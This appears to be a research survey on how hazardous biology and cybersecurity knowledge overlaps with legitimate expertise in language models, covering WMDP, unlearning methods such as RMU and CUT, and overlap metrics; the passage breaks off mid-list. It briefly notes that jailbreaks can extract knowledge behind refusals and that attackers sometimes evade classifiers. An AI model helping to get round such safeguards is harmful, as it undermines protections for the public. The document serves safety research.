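# How far dangerous knowledge and legitimate expertise overlap inside language models

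## What counts as hazardous knowledge and what lies next to it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting what comes next in a very large body of text. In the process, it also learns a good deal of science and engineering. Some of that knowledge, mostly in biology and cybersecurity, would materially help someone trying to cause mass harm, and researchers call it hazardous knowledge. Adjacent expertise is the knowledge closely related to it, such as the general virology that vaccine researchers use every day or the attack techniques that security engineers study to fix vulnerabilities before someone exploits them. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve both good and bad ends.

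If a model loses the knowledge that helps an attacker, it may also lose knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher or security engineer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) warned in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, that removing dual-use knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers, especially in cybersecurity. The extent of this harm depends partly on how much hazardous and legitimate knowledge share structure inside the model. Many papers call this overlap entanglement.

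### Four safeguards

Overlap matters more for some safeguards than for others. Developers mainly use four:

- Refusal training teaches a trained model to decline unsafe requests. The knowledge stays in the model, so a jailbreak, meaning a prompt built to get round the refusals, can still draw it out.
- Classifiers are separate models that screen users' requests or the main model's output and block what looks dangerous. They leave the main model as it was, and determined attackers sometimes get past them.
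- Data filtering takes documents on the dangerous topic out of the training text, so that the model never learns from them. Sorting hundreds of millions of documents is rough work, and a filter will either let some dangerous text through or throw out useful text with it.
- Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The method that Li and colleagues published with their test, RMU, scrambles the model's internal processing of texts on the dangerous topic and holds it steady on other texts.

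Refusals and classifiers hinder a vaccine researcher only when a legitimate request is mistaken for a dangerous one. Data filtering and unlearning remove knowledge for every user of the resulting model. A developer can keep an unrestricted copy for approved users, as Li and colleagues suggest for security professionals and virology researchers, but everyone else still loses legitimate knowledge if the removal is too broad.

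### Parameters, activations and features

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed afterward. When a user types a sentence, the network turns it into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds using its own parameters. The numbers the layers produce are called activations. They exist only while the model processes a text, and they differ between texts. The models that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained to study data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* have 6.9 billion parameters in 32 layers, and each layer outputs 4,096 numbers for every word or piece of a word.

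Those 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and particular directions in that space tend to stand for particular things. Such a direction is a feature. Two everyday examples come from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject: "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". In the simplest account, the activations *h* are a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

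*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*w*ₙ

Here *w*₁ might be the dog direction and *f*₁ the amount of dog in the text.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and text has far more recognisable properties than that. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using some directions that are not at right angles and so partly overlap. This is called superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks.

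An example with colours, like those in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), shows how features interfere when a layer holds more of them than it has dimensions. Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents red, green and blue as arrows of length 1, set 120 degrees apart. A later layer measures how much green is present by how far the activations reach along the green arrow. Pure red gives a reading of 1 for red and −½ for each of the others. The −½ readings are interference, and a layer that treats negative readings as zero removes them. If red and green occur together, each reads ½ and blue reads −1, so the layer finds the right colours at half their strength. If all three occur together, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme works only when few features are active at the same time, which is usually the case in text because most sentences, for example,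 do not mention a dog and are not in French.

Features with unrelated meanings can overlap because the model lacks room to keep them separate, so a hazardous feature will probably overlap a little with many others. Finding that it overlaps with general virology therefore means little until someone compares that overlap with the overlap between unrelated topics. Researchers also often find that a single neuron, one of the individual numbers in the list of activations, responds to several features. Shi and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the feature directions are at right angles to each other, because those directions do not line up with individual neurons. Counting the neurons that respond to both hazardous and harmless text can therefore exaggerate how much the two share.

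### Texts, representations and parameters

Claims about overlap often conflate shared vocabulary, shared reasoning pathways and shared weights. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, starts from the premise that hazardous and benign tasks share vocabulary, sentence constructions and reasoning pathways, so that unrestrained training updates spread through shared weight matrices and damage the model's knowledge of legitimate science. These kinds of overlap need separate evidence, because the first concerns texts, the second what the model computes, and the third where it stores what it has learned.

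Two texts overlap in subject matter when they cover the same things, which a person can judge by reading them. Their representations inside a model overlap when they produce similar activations or activate the same features. Their parameters overlap when training on one text changes weights that the model uses to process the other. Parameter overlap is the most directly relevant to unlearning methods that change weights, but it can't be determined by reading the texts.

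Two sets of text can overlap almost completely in subject matter while the parameters a model uses for them overlap very little. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate a collection of simple English children's stories into Spanish, so that both languages covered the same subject matter. They then trained a small model of 64 million parameters on both versions, using a form of gradient routing, which lets chosen data update only chosen parameters. They reserved a small part of each layer for Spanish (one of its 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of its 2,048 hidden units) and kept Spanish text from changing the rest. When they set the reserved parameters to zero after training, the model lost most of its ability to predict Spanish but kept its English, though the quality was somewhat lower than in a model that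 had never seen the labelled Spanish text.

The example makes a clean separation look easier than it usually would be, though. Spanish and English are easy to tell apart because they use mostly different words, while a hazardous virology paper and a harmless one share much of their vocabulary. The researchers also imposed the separation during training, whereas an ordinary model may well use all its parameters for both languages. Even in the researchers' model, the two languages shared the table that turns words into numbers.

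The mismatch can also run the other way, with unrelated properties overlapping inside a model. Whether a text is in French has nothing to do with whether it mentions a dog, but the directions that represent these properties may overlap in a crowded layer, and both properties pass through the same weight matrices. So whether an expert finds dangerous and harmless material nearly indistinguishable or confidently separates them, that judgment doesn't establish whether a model stores them together or apart.

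### A public stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Researchers need samples of hazardous knowledge to measure any of this, but a public collection of real samples would help attackers. They usually use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) instead, a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. (*The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's plain-language summary of the first release, gives 4,157; the revised version is smaller.) The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop.

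Li and colleagues had academics and technical consultants write the questions for WMDP. The writers began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to go through, and wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The team sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. In biology, the lowest level is the content of an introductory course, the middle is expert-level virology, and the top is knowledge of how to make a weapon. WMDP draws on the middle level. Its questions cover precursors of hazardous knowledge (research that dangerous work would build on), neighbours (topics close to the sensitive ones) and components (single parts of something that is dangerous only when whole).

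The team removed sensitive questions in several rounds. It immediately dropped any that seemed dangerous to domain experts under their own risk models. Two more experts examined each question in biology and chemistry, where most of the concern lay. Lawyers then assessed the set against United States export controls.

The WMDP questions are safe to publish because they deliberately leave out the most dangerous knowledge. They cover dual-use material instead, where hazardous knowledge and adjacent expertise meet, which blurs the boundary that researchers use them to measure. A good virologist should do well on the biology part. It has 228 questions on viral vectors, which Li and colleagues describe as having significant benefits for treatments such as gene therapy. The team classifies 271 of the cybersecurity questions as "background knowledge" and 127 of the chemistry questions as "general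 knowledge". When a study finds that "hazardous" knowledge as measured by WMDP overlaps with ordinary virology, part of that overlap comes from the choice of questions and would exist however the model stored the most dangerous knowledge.

The texts that researchers use for unlearning have the same difficulty. An unlearning method needs a forget set of texts whose content the model should lose and a retain set of texts whose content it should keep. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the published research papers behind the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, they collected passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and kept those that a language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive content. They also assembled retain sets of general biology and general computing, but trained with ordinary Wikipedia articles instead because RMU worked better when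 the retain texts were plainly different from the forget texts. The training therefore used no texts chosen to preserve the model's knowledge of harmless virology.

Later work therefore often singles out an adjacent set, the texts closest to the forget set that the model should retain. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) splits its retain data into adjacent and remote parts in experiments on image recognition. The distinction matters because an average over all the retained data can hide losses in the adjacent set, where *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds them concentrated.

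Li and colleagues tested whether their proxy tracks actual hazardous knowledge. They had withheld 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to release, and they gave these to Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, before and after unlearning with RMU. The model's accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2% (random guessing would score 25%). Its accuracy on the withheld questions was similar to the public figure both times, so unlearning aimed at the proxy also affected more dangerous material that the public test leaves out.

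This evidence is useful but limited. It covers one model, one method and only biology. With 122 questions, chance alone can move a score by eight or nine points in either direction. The private questions were also written through the same process as the public ones and may share their quirks. More important for the question of overlap, a method that removed all knowledge of virology would also pass this check. RMU came close to doing that, cutting the same model's score on the virology section of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 52.4% to 25.9%. The check supports the claim that removing the proxy knowledge also removes the hazardous knowledge, but it cannot show that related legitimate knowledge is left intact.

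Some of the score does not reflect knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They also showed three language models the answer options without the questions. Each model got at least half right, and all three were correct on the same 405 questions, 31.81% of the total. One of the team's models, trained on unfiltered text, scored 73.33% on those 405 and 43.20% on the remaining 868. A drop on the full test after unlearning can therefore mean that a model has lost knowledge of virology, or only that it has become worse at guessing.

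Developers still use WMDP in 2026 and usually state such limits. Four open models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) score between 78.1% and 86.4% on the biology part. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the chemistry part and describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to develop or deploy a weapon. Li and colleagues had similarly written that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. They also chose not to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure whether the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to general ability.

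The proxy even affects how researchers check for harmless knowledge. To test whether their filtered models still understood benign biology, O'Brien and colleagues used the high-school and college biology sections of MMLU but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with WMDP. This makes the measurement cleaner, but it doesn't test the subjects whose loss a vaccine researcher would notice first.

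## How overlap inside a model is measured

Researchers have five main ways to measure overlap. Three inspect a trained model by comparing the activations that two sets of text produce, the weight changes needed to forget each of two facts, or the features that two sets of text activate. The other two alter the model or its training data. Researchers either remove one body of knowledge and test what else the model does worse, or train a model without text from a domain and test how well it predicts that text anyway. Two topics can look close by one method and distant by another.

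### Distances between clouds of activations

To measure how much two topics overlap inside a model, a researcher can run several hundred texts on each topic through it and record one layer's activations for each text. Each text's activations are a point, so each topic forms a cloud of points. The more the two clouds mix, the less that layer distinguishes the topics. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) used three measures of this kind to compare biology with other subjects in small language models.

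The Variance Entanglement Score (VES) divides the spread within the clouds by the gap between them. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed it for image classifiers. Write *r* for the points of the retain set *R*, *s* for the points of the forget set *S*, *r̄* and *s̄* for the centres of the two clouds, and *m* for the centre of all the points together. Then:

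VES = [ (1/|*R*|) Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)² + (1/|*S*|) Σⱼ (*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)² ] ÷ ½ [ (*r̄* − *m*)² + (*s̄* − *m*)² ]

A higher score means more overlap.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function *k* that rates how similar two points are. The common Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the researcher chooses a width that sets how fast it falls. MMD compares the average similarity within each cloud with the average similarity across them:

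MMD² = avg *k*(*r*, *r*′) + avg *k*(*s*, *s*′) − 2 avg *k*(*r*, *s*)

A higher MMD means less overlap. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) explains that MMD is a true distance between distributions when it uses a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian. It is then zero only when the two distributions are identical, so with enough samples it can detect any difference between them, including in shape.

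The Wasserstein distance measures how far the points in one cloud would have to move to form the other. In one dimension, it is easy to calculate by sorting the points in each cloud, pairing them in order, and averaging the squared gaps between pairs.

*W*² = (1/*N*) Σₖ (*r*₍ₖ₎ − *s*₍ₖ₎)²

Here *r*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th smallest of *N* points. The exact calculation is slow for large clouds in many dimensions, so researchers project both clouds onto *M* random lines, compute *W*² on each line and average the results. Sisouk, Delon and Tierny (2025), in *A User's Guide to Sampling Strategies for Sliced Optimal Transport*, describe this sliced version, *SW*²:

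*SW*² = (1/*M*) Σⱼ *W*²(*R* and *S* projected onto line *j*)

Again, a higher value means less overlap.

Suppose a layer produced only one number per text, and two soup recipes gave 0 and 2. If two astronomy texts give 6 and 8, each point travels 6, and *W*² is (36 + 36)/2 = 36. If two baking texts give 1 and 3, each point travels 1, and *W*² is 1. For the VES, soup and astronomy have centres at 1 and 7, with a common centre of 4, and each cloud has a variance of 1. Their score is (1 + 1) ÷ ½(9 + 9), or about 0.22, while soup and baking score 8. MMD also ranks baking as closer to soup, but the three measures can rank pairs differently when the clouds are less tidy.

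| Texts compared with soup (0 and 2) | Positions | VES (higher = more overlap) | MMD², kernel width 2 (higher = less overlap) | *W*² (higher = less overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | 1 and 3 | 8 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Astronomy | 6 and 8 | 0.22 | 1.53 | 36 |
| Travel | 2 and 12 | 2.89 | 0.50 | 52 |
| Music | −4 and 6 | no finite value | 1.16 | 16 |
| Computer code | 60 and 62 | 0.002 | 1.61 | 3,600 |

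The travel texts have the same centre as the astronomy texts but are more spread out. They overlap with the soup recipes more than the astronomy texts do according to VES and MMD, but less according to *W*². The music texts have the same centre as the soup recipes, so VES divides by zero, even though no music text is within a distance of 4 of any recipe. Computer code is ten times as far from the soup recipes as astronomy is, and *W*² rises a hundredfold, but MMD² barely changes because the similarity across the clouds was already close to zero. Agreement between the three measures is therefore better evidence than any one of them alone, and in the models that Wybitul and colleagues trained, all three agreed on the direction of change.

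Some technical choices also affect the values. Wybitul and colleagues added up five Gaussian kernels of different widths, so that no single width decided the result, and used 512 random lines in a space of 1,024 dimensions. The error from using random lines shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many lines. Sisouk and colleagues point out that a sliced distance of zero guarantees identical clouds only if there are more lines than dimensions. With 512 lines, researchers can track changes between models but can't confirm that two clouds are identical. For MMD, many researchers use the unbiased estimator that *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives, which skips comparing each point with itself. On the soup and baking texts, this estimator gives −0.27, which is impossible for a squared distance and is a sign that two points per cloud are far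 too few.

Even with plenty of data, a large distance shows only that a layer distinguishes two topics. A single direction that encodes "this is about biology" can separate the two sets of activations even if the model uses the same features for everything else in those texts. The distance also doesn't show which weights the model uses.

### Similarity of weight updates

Unlearning usually works by changing a model's weights, so overlap can also be measured by comparing the changes needed to unlearn different facts. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, calculated the update that would make a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". They compared it with the corresponding update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", using cosine similarity, which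 is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was 0.84. By this measure, unlearning France's capital disrupts the model's knowledge of Spain's capital 84% as strongly as its knowledge of France's.

For one word and one weight matrix, a training update is the product of the activations coming into the matrix and a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the matrix's output should change. The cosine similarity of two such updates is the similarity of their activations multiplied by the similarity of their gradients. For instance, if the activations have a similarity of 0.95 and the gradients 0.88, the updates have a similarity of about 0.84. Sondej and Yang found that the activations just before the answer were very similar for different facts, and the gradients somewhat less so. Most of what the model represents at that point is general.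 There are many ways to make a model less likely to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, such as making it forget what "capital" means, and most of them also make it less likely to answer "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Spain.

More distant facts shared much less with the Paris update: 10% for salt containing sodium and 8% for diamond containing carbon. But wording also mattered a great deal. The same fact about Paris scored 54% in German, 48% in Spanish, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. A different fact in nearly the same words shared far more of the update than the same fact in another language. A high similarity between a hazardous sentence and a harmless one could likewise come from their wording.

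This measure comes closest to parameter overlap, but it describes only the first small step of unlearning. It doesn't mean the model would lose 84% of what it knows about Madrid. Unlearning takes many steps, and most methods also train on a retain set at the same time, which counteracts the damage. Sondej and Yang used the result to motivate their method, CIR, which removes the common components before it computes an update.

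### Counts of shared features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers can use one to list which features are activated by hazardous texts, by harmless texts, and by both. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison between abstracts on expert-level virology and abstracts on general biology. The features most specific to the virology texts concerned viruses and how disease spreads, while those most specific to the general texts concerned topics like anatomy and research methods. The features frequent in both were mainly formatting and structural elements, with little biological content.

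This result may understate how much the two subjects share, because the researchers described the ten most salient features in each group, and picking the extremes makes any separation look cleaner than it is. General virology might well show up in the features in between, which are active on both kinds of text but more on one. Any count also depends on how often a feature must be active to be included.

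The features can be hard to interpret. In one of the two models, Gemma-2-2B, the features selected for virology included one whose automatic label referred to flowers and another whose label referred to financial crises. The first was also active on texts about viral replication, and the second on texts about poisoning and terrorism. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that either the SAE had blended separate concepts or the labels were incomplete. If the SAE blended them, the overlap may exist only in the SAE and not in the language model. An SAE also reproduces activations only approximately, so a count of its features misses whatever the SAE leaves out.

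### Side effects of removal

Researchers can also remove the hazardous knowledge and test what else the model has lost. The result depends heavily on the removal method. Ashuach and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B. One of them, RMU, cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 68.3% to 34.5% and accuracy on school and college biology from 76.8% to 67.8%. Their own method, CRISP, cut the hazardous score further, to 30.9%, but lowered the ordinary biology score only to 74.1%. Both methods were tested on the same questions, so most of RMU's nine-point loss in ordinary biology was avoidable. The loss caused by any one method is therefore at most an upper limit on the overlap, and a more careful method may lower it.

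The results also depend on which side effects researchers look for. Researchers who checked only MMLU would have missed most of the damage RMU did to the same model. Its score on the whole of MMLU fell by less than two points, but its fluency when writing about related topics, which another language model rated from 0 to 2, fell from 1.24 to 0.56.

Overlap is easier to measure when the test questions vary in how closely they relate to the removed material. In *TOFU* (2024), an unlearning test built on invented authors, researchers made Llama-2-7B forget 5% of the authors and tested it on four sets of questions. Scores fell on all four, and fell more on questions closer to the forgotten material. They dropped sharply for the other invented authors and less for real ones. Overlap would produce this pattern, whereas general damage to the model should hurt distant subjects about as much as close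 ones.

### Transfer to a domain the model never saw

Transfer is how well a model predicts text from a domain left out of its training. Researchers usually measure it by the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts each next word better. If a model that has never read a virology paper predicts virology papers almost as well as one that has read thousands, then most of what it needs to predict them can be learned from other text.

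Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tried this with children's stories sorted by topic in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). A model trained without the stories in the category "A Deadline or Time Limit" predicted them as well as an ordinary model did about 65% of the way through its training. That ability may have little to do with deadlines, since a model that knows English and how children's stories go can already predict most of the words. The researchers suspect that most transfer in small models comes from this general language structure. A raw transfer figure will therefore overstate how much specialised knowledge two domains share.

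The measured overlap also depends on how finely researchers divide the training text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from a model's training text while trying to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), and measured the model's loss on medical and biology papers. When both methods raised the loss on medical papers by the same amount, removing whole documents raised the loss on biology papers more. Some of the apparent overlap between the two subjects therefore arises because the same documents discuss both.

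Transfer also can't show where a model stores shared knowledge. It is measured on a model that never learned one of the two domains, and a model that learns both may still store them separately, as the model with separate parameters for Spanish did.

### How the numbers mislead

Most overlap scores cannot safely be compared with one another. Zhao and colleagues built forget sets with low, medium and high overlap from two collections of images. The average scores were 310, 1,077 and 1,612 for the collection with 10 kinds of image, and 964, 2,831 and 3,877 for the one with 100, so a score of about 1,000 is medium in the first collection but low in the second. This is partly because of the formula. If the centres of two clouds of points are a distance *d* apart, the denominator of the VES is *d*²/4 when the clouds have equal numbers of points and close to *d*²/2 when one has far fewer points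 than the other. Changing the relative number of points can therefore almost halve the score without either cloud moving. The sliced Wasserstein distance depends on the number of dimensions. Moving a cloud by 6 gives 36 in one dimension, but an average of 36/1,024, about 0.035, in 1,024 dimensions.

Wybitul and colleagues warn that their values are not comparable across pairs of domains, so for each pair they reported the logarithm of the ratio between a model's value and the value for a model with ordinary training. This ratio can show whether a change in training moved biology away from other subjects, but not whether biology lies closer to medicine than to history. They expected a control pair without biology to stay roughly constant, but it also moved apart, though three to four times less. Not every measured change therefore results from what researchers meant to change.

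The choice of layer can also make a measurement misleading. Wybitul and colleagues measured distances at the last of 16 layers but used RMU to change the weights of layers 5 to 7. Two topics might be well separated at the last layer and still be mixed together in the layers the unlearning method changes. Ashuach and colleagues examined SAE features in later layers because those tend to be easier to interpret, which is sensible, but their findings may not hold for earlier layers.

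Most distance measures also average over whole texts. Wybitul and colleagues reduced each passage of up to 1,024 tokens to one average vector. In a 1,024-token passage, 20 tokens of specialised knowledge would make up only 2% of the average, so a large difference in how the model represents them could be lost. Yet a few tokens can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from stray French phrases in English documents.

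Differences in format are perhaps the easiest to mistake for differences in knowledge. In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on SAE features to recognise when a model was using hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They examined some of its false alarms on harmless questions and traced several to features of style. One feature responded to confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the forget set but had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Shared formatting can also hide a real difference, because any two sets of scientific abstracts will share features for citations and section headings. To guard against this, Roland and colleagues added general scientific papers to the main training data and processed them in the same way as the specialist ones. The wording of a question can matter as much as the format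 of a document. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), one Harry Potter prompt's entanglement score rose from 1.37 to 71.2 across different framings.

### Why correlation does not show use

Distances between clouds and counts of shared features show only correlations, because researchers measure them without changing anything inside the model. A soup recipe and a laboratory protocol might both activate a feature for numbered lists, but that doesn't mean the model needs the feature to answer questions about either. To find out, researchers would have to disable the feature and see whether the answers get worse.

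Even when an overlap score predicts how hard unlearning will be, something other than overlap may explain the difficulty. Zhao and colleagues found that every unlearning method they tried did worse when the forget and retain sets overlapped more. But they built the low-overlap sets from the images farthest from the centre of the whole collection. Those images were also the most unusual, which might be why they were easier to remove. Wybitul and colleagues object that earlier studies of overlap kept the model fixed and varied either the data or the unlearning method, which also changes other things.

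The direction of a correlation can even reverse, depending on the unlearning method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* scored facts by how strongly they connect to other facts in a model. Before unlearning, the model recalled well-connected facts more easily, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. After one unlearning method, the correlation was weaker but still positive. After another, which trains the model to assign lower probability to the texts it is meant to forget, the correlation was negative in all eight combinations of subject and model, averaging between −0.14 and −0.25. Better-connected facts then tended to be less likely to survive, so the score alone could not predict which facts a given method would destroy.

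Removing knowledge and testing for side effects does change the model, but it can damage more than the structure that hazardous and harmless knowledge share. Ashuach and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a harmless opening about viral replication after applying the unlearning method RMU, and the model continued with a jumble of short, repeated words. A model in that state will fail to explain harmless virology whether or not it stored that knowledge together with the hazardous kind. Stronger evidence would come from varying how much structure the two kinds of knowledge share, while keeping the texts and the unlearning method fixed, and checking whether the damage changes as well.

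## The view that the two share too much to be cut apart

On this view, a developer can't remove the knowledge that would help an attacker and keep the knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher, because most of it is the same knowledge. Two arguments support the view, and they need different evidence. The first is that a model can work out dangerous knowledge from ordinary facts, wherever it stores them. The second is that the two kinds of knowledge use the same activations and weights, so removing one damages the other.

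### Dangerous ability from harmless parts

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that a model may regain a removed ability by recombining harmless knowledge it still has. For instance, if unlearning removes one route to a dangerous chemical, the model might still produce another from its general chemistry knowledge. They add that entanglement makes it hard to predict what else unlearning will remove. They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because a request to delete someone's data concerns specific records rather than a general ability.

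A post on the online forum LessWrong, *critique of machine unlearning*, puts the argument in a general form. A model that knows that zebras are mammals and that mammals are animals can work out that zebras are animals. A developer who wants the model to lose that conclusion has three options:

- Remove one of the two premises, which takes out more than the developer wanted.
- Remove the model's ability to draw inferences, which makes it useless.
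- Teach the model not to draw this one inference while it goes on drawing all the others.

The last option is difficult because neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and an exception for one pair of facts isn't simple. According to the post, the exception would probably be either shallow and easy to get around, or so broad that it damaged the model's reasoning elsewhere. The problem gets worse when several routes lead to the same conclusion, because the developer has to break every one of them.

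This argument is sound wherever the dangerous knowledge follows from the rest, but much expert knowledge can't be derived that way. For example, people often learn which of two laboratory techniques works better by trying both, because they can't work it out from a textbook. The post accepts that developers may be able to remove facts with few connections to others. It gives only an opinion, not a measurement, of how much of the world's knowledge is too well connected for that.

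The argument also doesn't depend on how a model stores knowledge. A model could store the two premises and the conclusion in entirely separate weights, lose only the conclusion, and then derive it again from the premises. Evidence that hazardous and harmless knowledge occupy different parts of a model would therefore not refute the argument.

In some cases it isn't clear what a developer should want the model to forget. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built an unlearning test called BLUR, give the example of a user who asks whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. This is an ordinary medical question, but Botox is botulinum toxin, which is also a potential weapon. They say it is unclear whether the question belongs with the knowledge to forget or to retain, and therefore unclear how a good unlearned model should answer it.

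### How RMU removes knowledge

Much of the evidence for shared structure comes from experiments with RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. Before training starts, the developer makes a frozen copy of the model, chooses one layer, and draws a random direction in that layer's activation space. A point a long way out in that direction becomes the target. Each training step then has three parts:

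1. The developer runs hazardous text through the model and measures the squared distance between its activations at the chosen layer and the target. This is the forget loss.
2. The developer runs ordinary text through both the model and its frozen copy and measures the squared distance between their activations. This is the retain loss.
3. The developer multiplies the retain loss by a weight α, adds it to the forget loss, and adjusts the parameters of a few layers to make the total smaller.

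The whole loss is:

*L* = avg ‖*h*(*x*_f) − *βξ*‖² + *α* avg ‖*h*(*x*_r) − *h*₀(*x*_r)‖²

Here *h* and *h*₀ are the activations of the model and its frozen copy, *x*_f is a forget text, *x*_r is a retain text, *ξ* is the random direction and *β* is the distance to the target. After training, hazardous text produces activations unlike anything the later layers learned to handle, so those layers can't turn them into a sensible answer. A higher α protects ordinary text better but makes the model slower to forget.

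This loss moves the activations of whole texts, without singling out the hazardous facts in them. If a harmless virology paper produces activations much like those of a hazardous one, the same changes to the weights will tend to move both. The retain loss can counteract this only for texts that resemble the retain set.

### Losses in the nearest subjects

The first release of the WMDP paper used an earlier version of the method, called CUT, with the same retain loss but a different target. Li and colleagues prompted the frozen model as a novice in a topic and as an expert, and took the difference between the resulting activations. They then pushed the activations of the model being trained along that difference on hazardous text. CUT lowered both tested models' scores on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP to between 24.9% and 30.9%, close to guessing. The table gives the effect on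 MMLU.

| MMLU score (%) | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Zephyr-7B lost all its measurable knowledge of virology, but its overall MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points. MMLU has 57 subjects, so the 29.5-point loss in virology lowers an equally weighted average by about half a point. The model's losses in college biology (one question out of 144) and college computer science (three out of 100) were small enough to be chance. Yi-34B, the larger and more knowledgeable model, lost more than Zephyr-7B in both of those subjects and in computer security, where it lost 38 points, but not in virology. RMU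 did little better than CUT on virology.

The losses were largest in the most closely related subjects, as in the *TOFU* test, which fits the argument from shared structure. Li and colleagues found something similar when they used CUT to remove school and university subjects from Zephyr-7B. Removing law lowered the model's score in jurisprudence from 71.3% to 32.4%, and removing economics lowered its score in econometrics from 45.6% to 36.8%. Removing physics lowered its mathematics score by only about a point, but that score was just 34.6% to begin with, so it had little room to fall.

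But Li and colleagues write that the model lost virology knowledge because the method, with only Wikipedia articles as its retain set, could not determine exactly what to unlearn and what to keep. If so, a better retain set or a better method might have preserved that knowledge. The scores fit both explanations equally well.

### Predicting which subjects suffer

Changes in a model's features can indicate which subjects it has lost. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, applied RMU to Zephyr-7B and two versions of Llama 3, then compared each unlearned model with its original. Their method, MNEME, uses a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but represents the activations of two models with a single list of features. For each feature, the crosscoder learns one direction for the original model and another for the unlearned model. If the direction is long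 for the original and short for the unlearned model, unlearning has weakened that feature.

The researchers trained each crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text, without access to the texts used for unlearning, and obtained around 100,000 features. Another language model read the passages that activated each feature most strongly, described what they had in common, and gave the feature a short subject label. The researchers then compared these labels with the MMLU subjects in which the unlearned model had got worse. MNEME identified the affected subjects with 96% accuracy for the smaller Llama model, 98% for Zephyr-7B and 92% for the larger Llama model. Random guessing scored 47%, and GPT-4o, asked to guess from how closely subjects seemed related, also did much worse than MNEME.

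GPT-4o's poor result suggests that people might also struggle to predict unlearning's side effects from subject matter alone, as Barez and colleagues feared. It is weaker evidence that hazardous and harmless knowledge share structure. MNEME compares a model before and after unlearning, so it detects damage but does not show that the affected subjects shared features with the hazardous texts beforehand. RMU could weaken a chemistry feature just by disturbing the layer that carries it. Kassem and colleagues call their evidence correlational. They attribute the lower accuracy on the larger Llama model to greater entanglement, but didn't measure entanglement, and Zephyr-7B, which is nearly as large, gave the best result of the three.

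### Harmless questions beside hazardous text

A subject test like MMLU asks each question on its own, but a biologist may well ask a harmless question in the middle of a document about pathogens. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, call a model's ability to cope with this its forget-adjacent utility: how well it answers harmless questions when the prompt also contains material from the domain it was meant to forget. They measured it in three ways, none of which changes the correct answer:

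- They replaced a wrong answer option with a term from the forgotten domain. In one example, a question about what a keloid is (a kind of scar) gained the name of a virus as an option.
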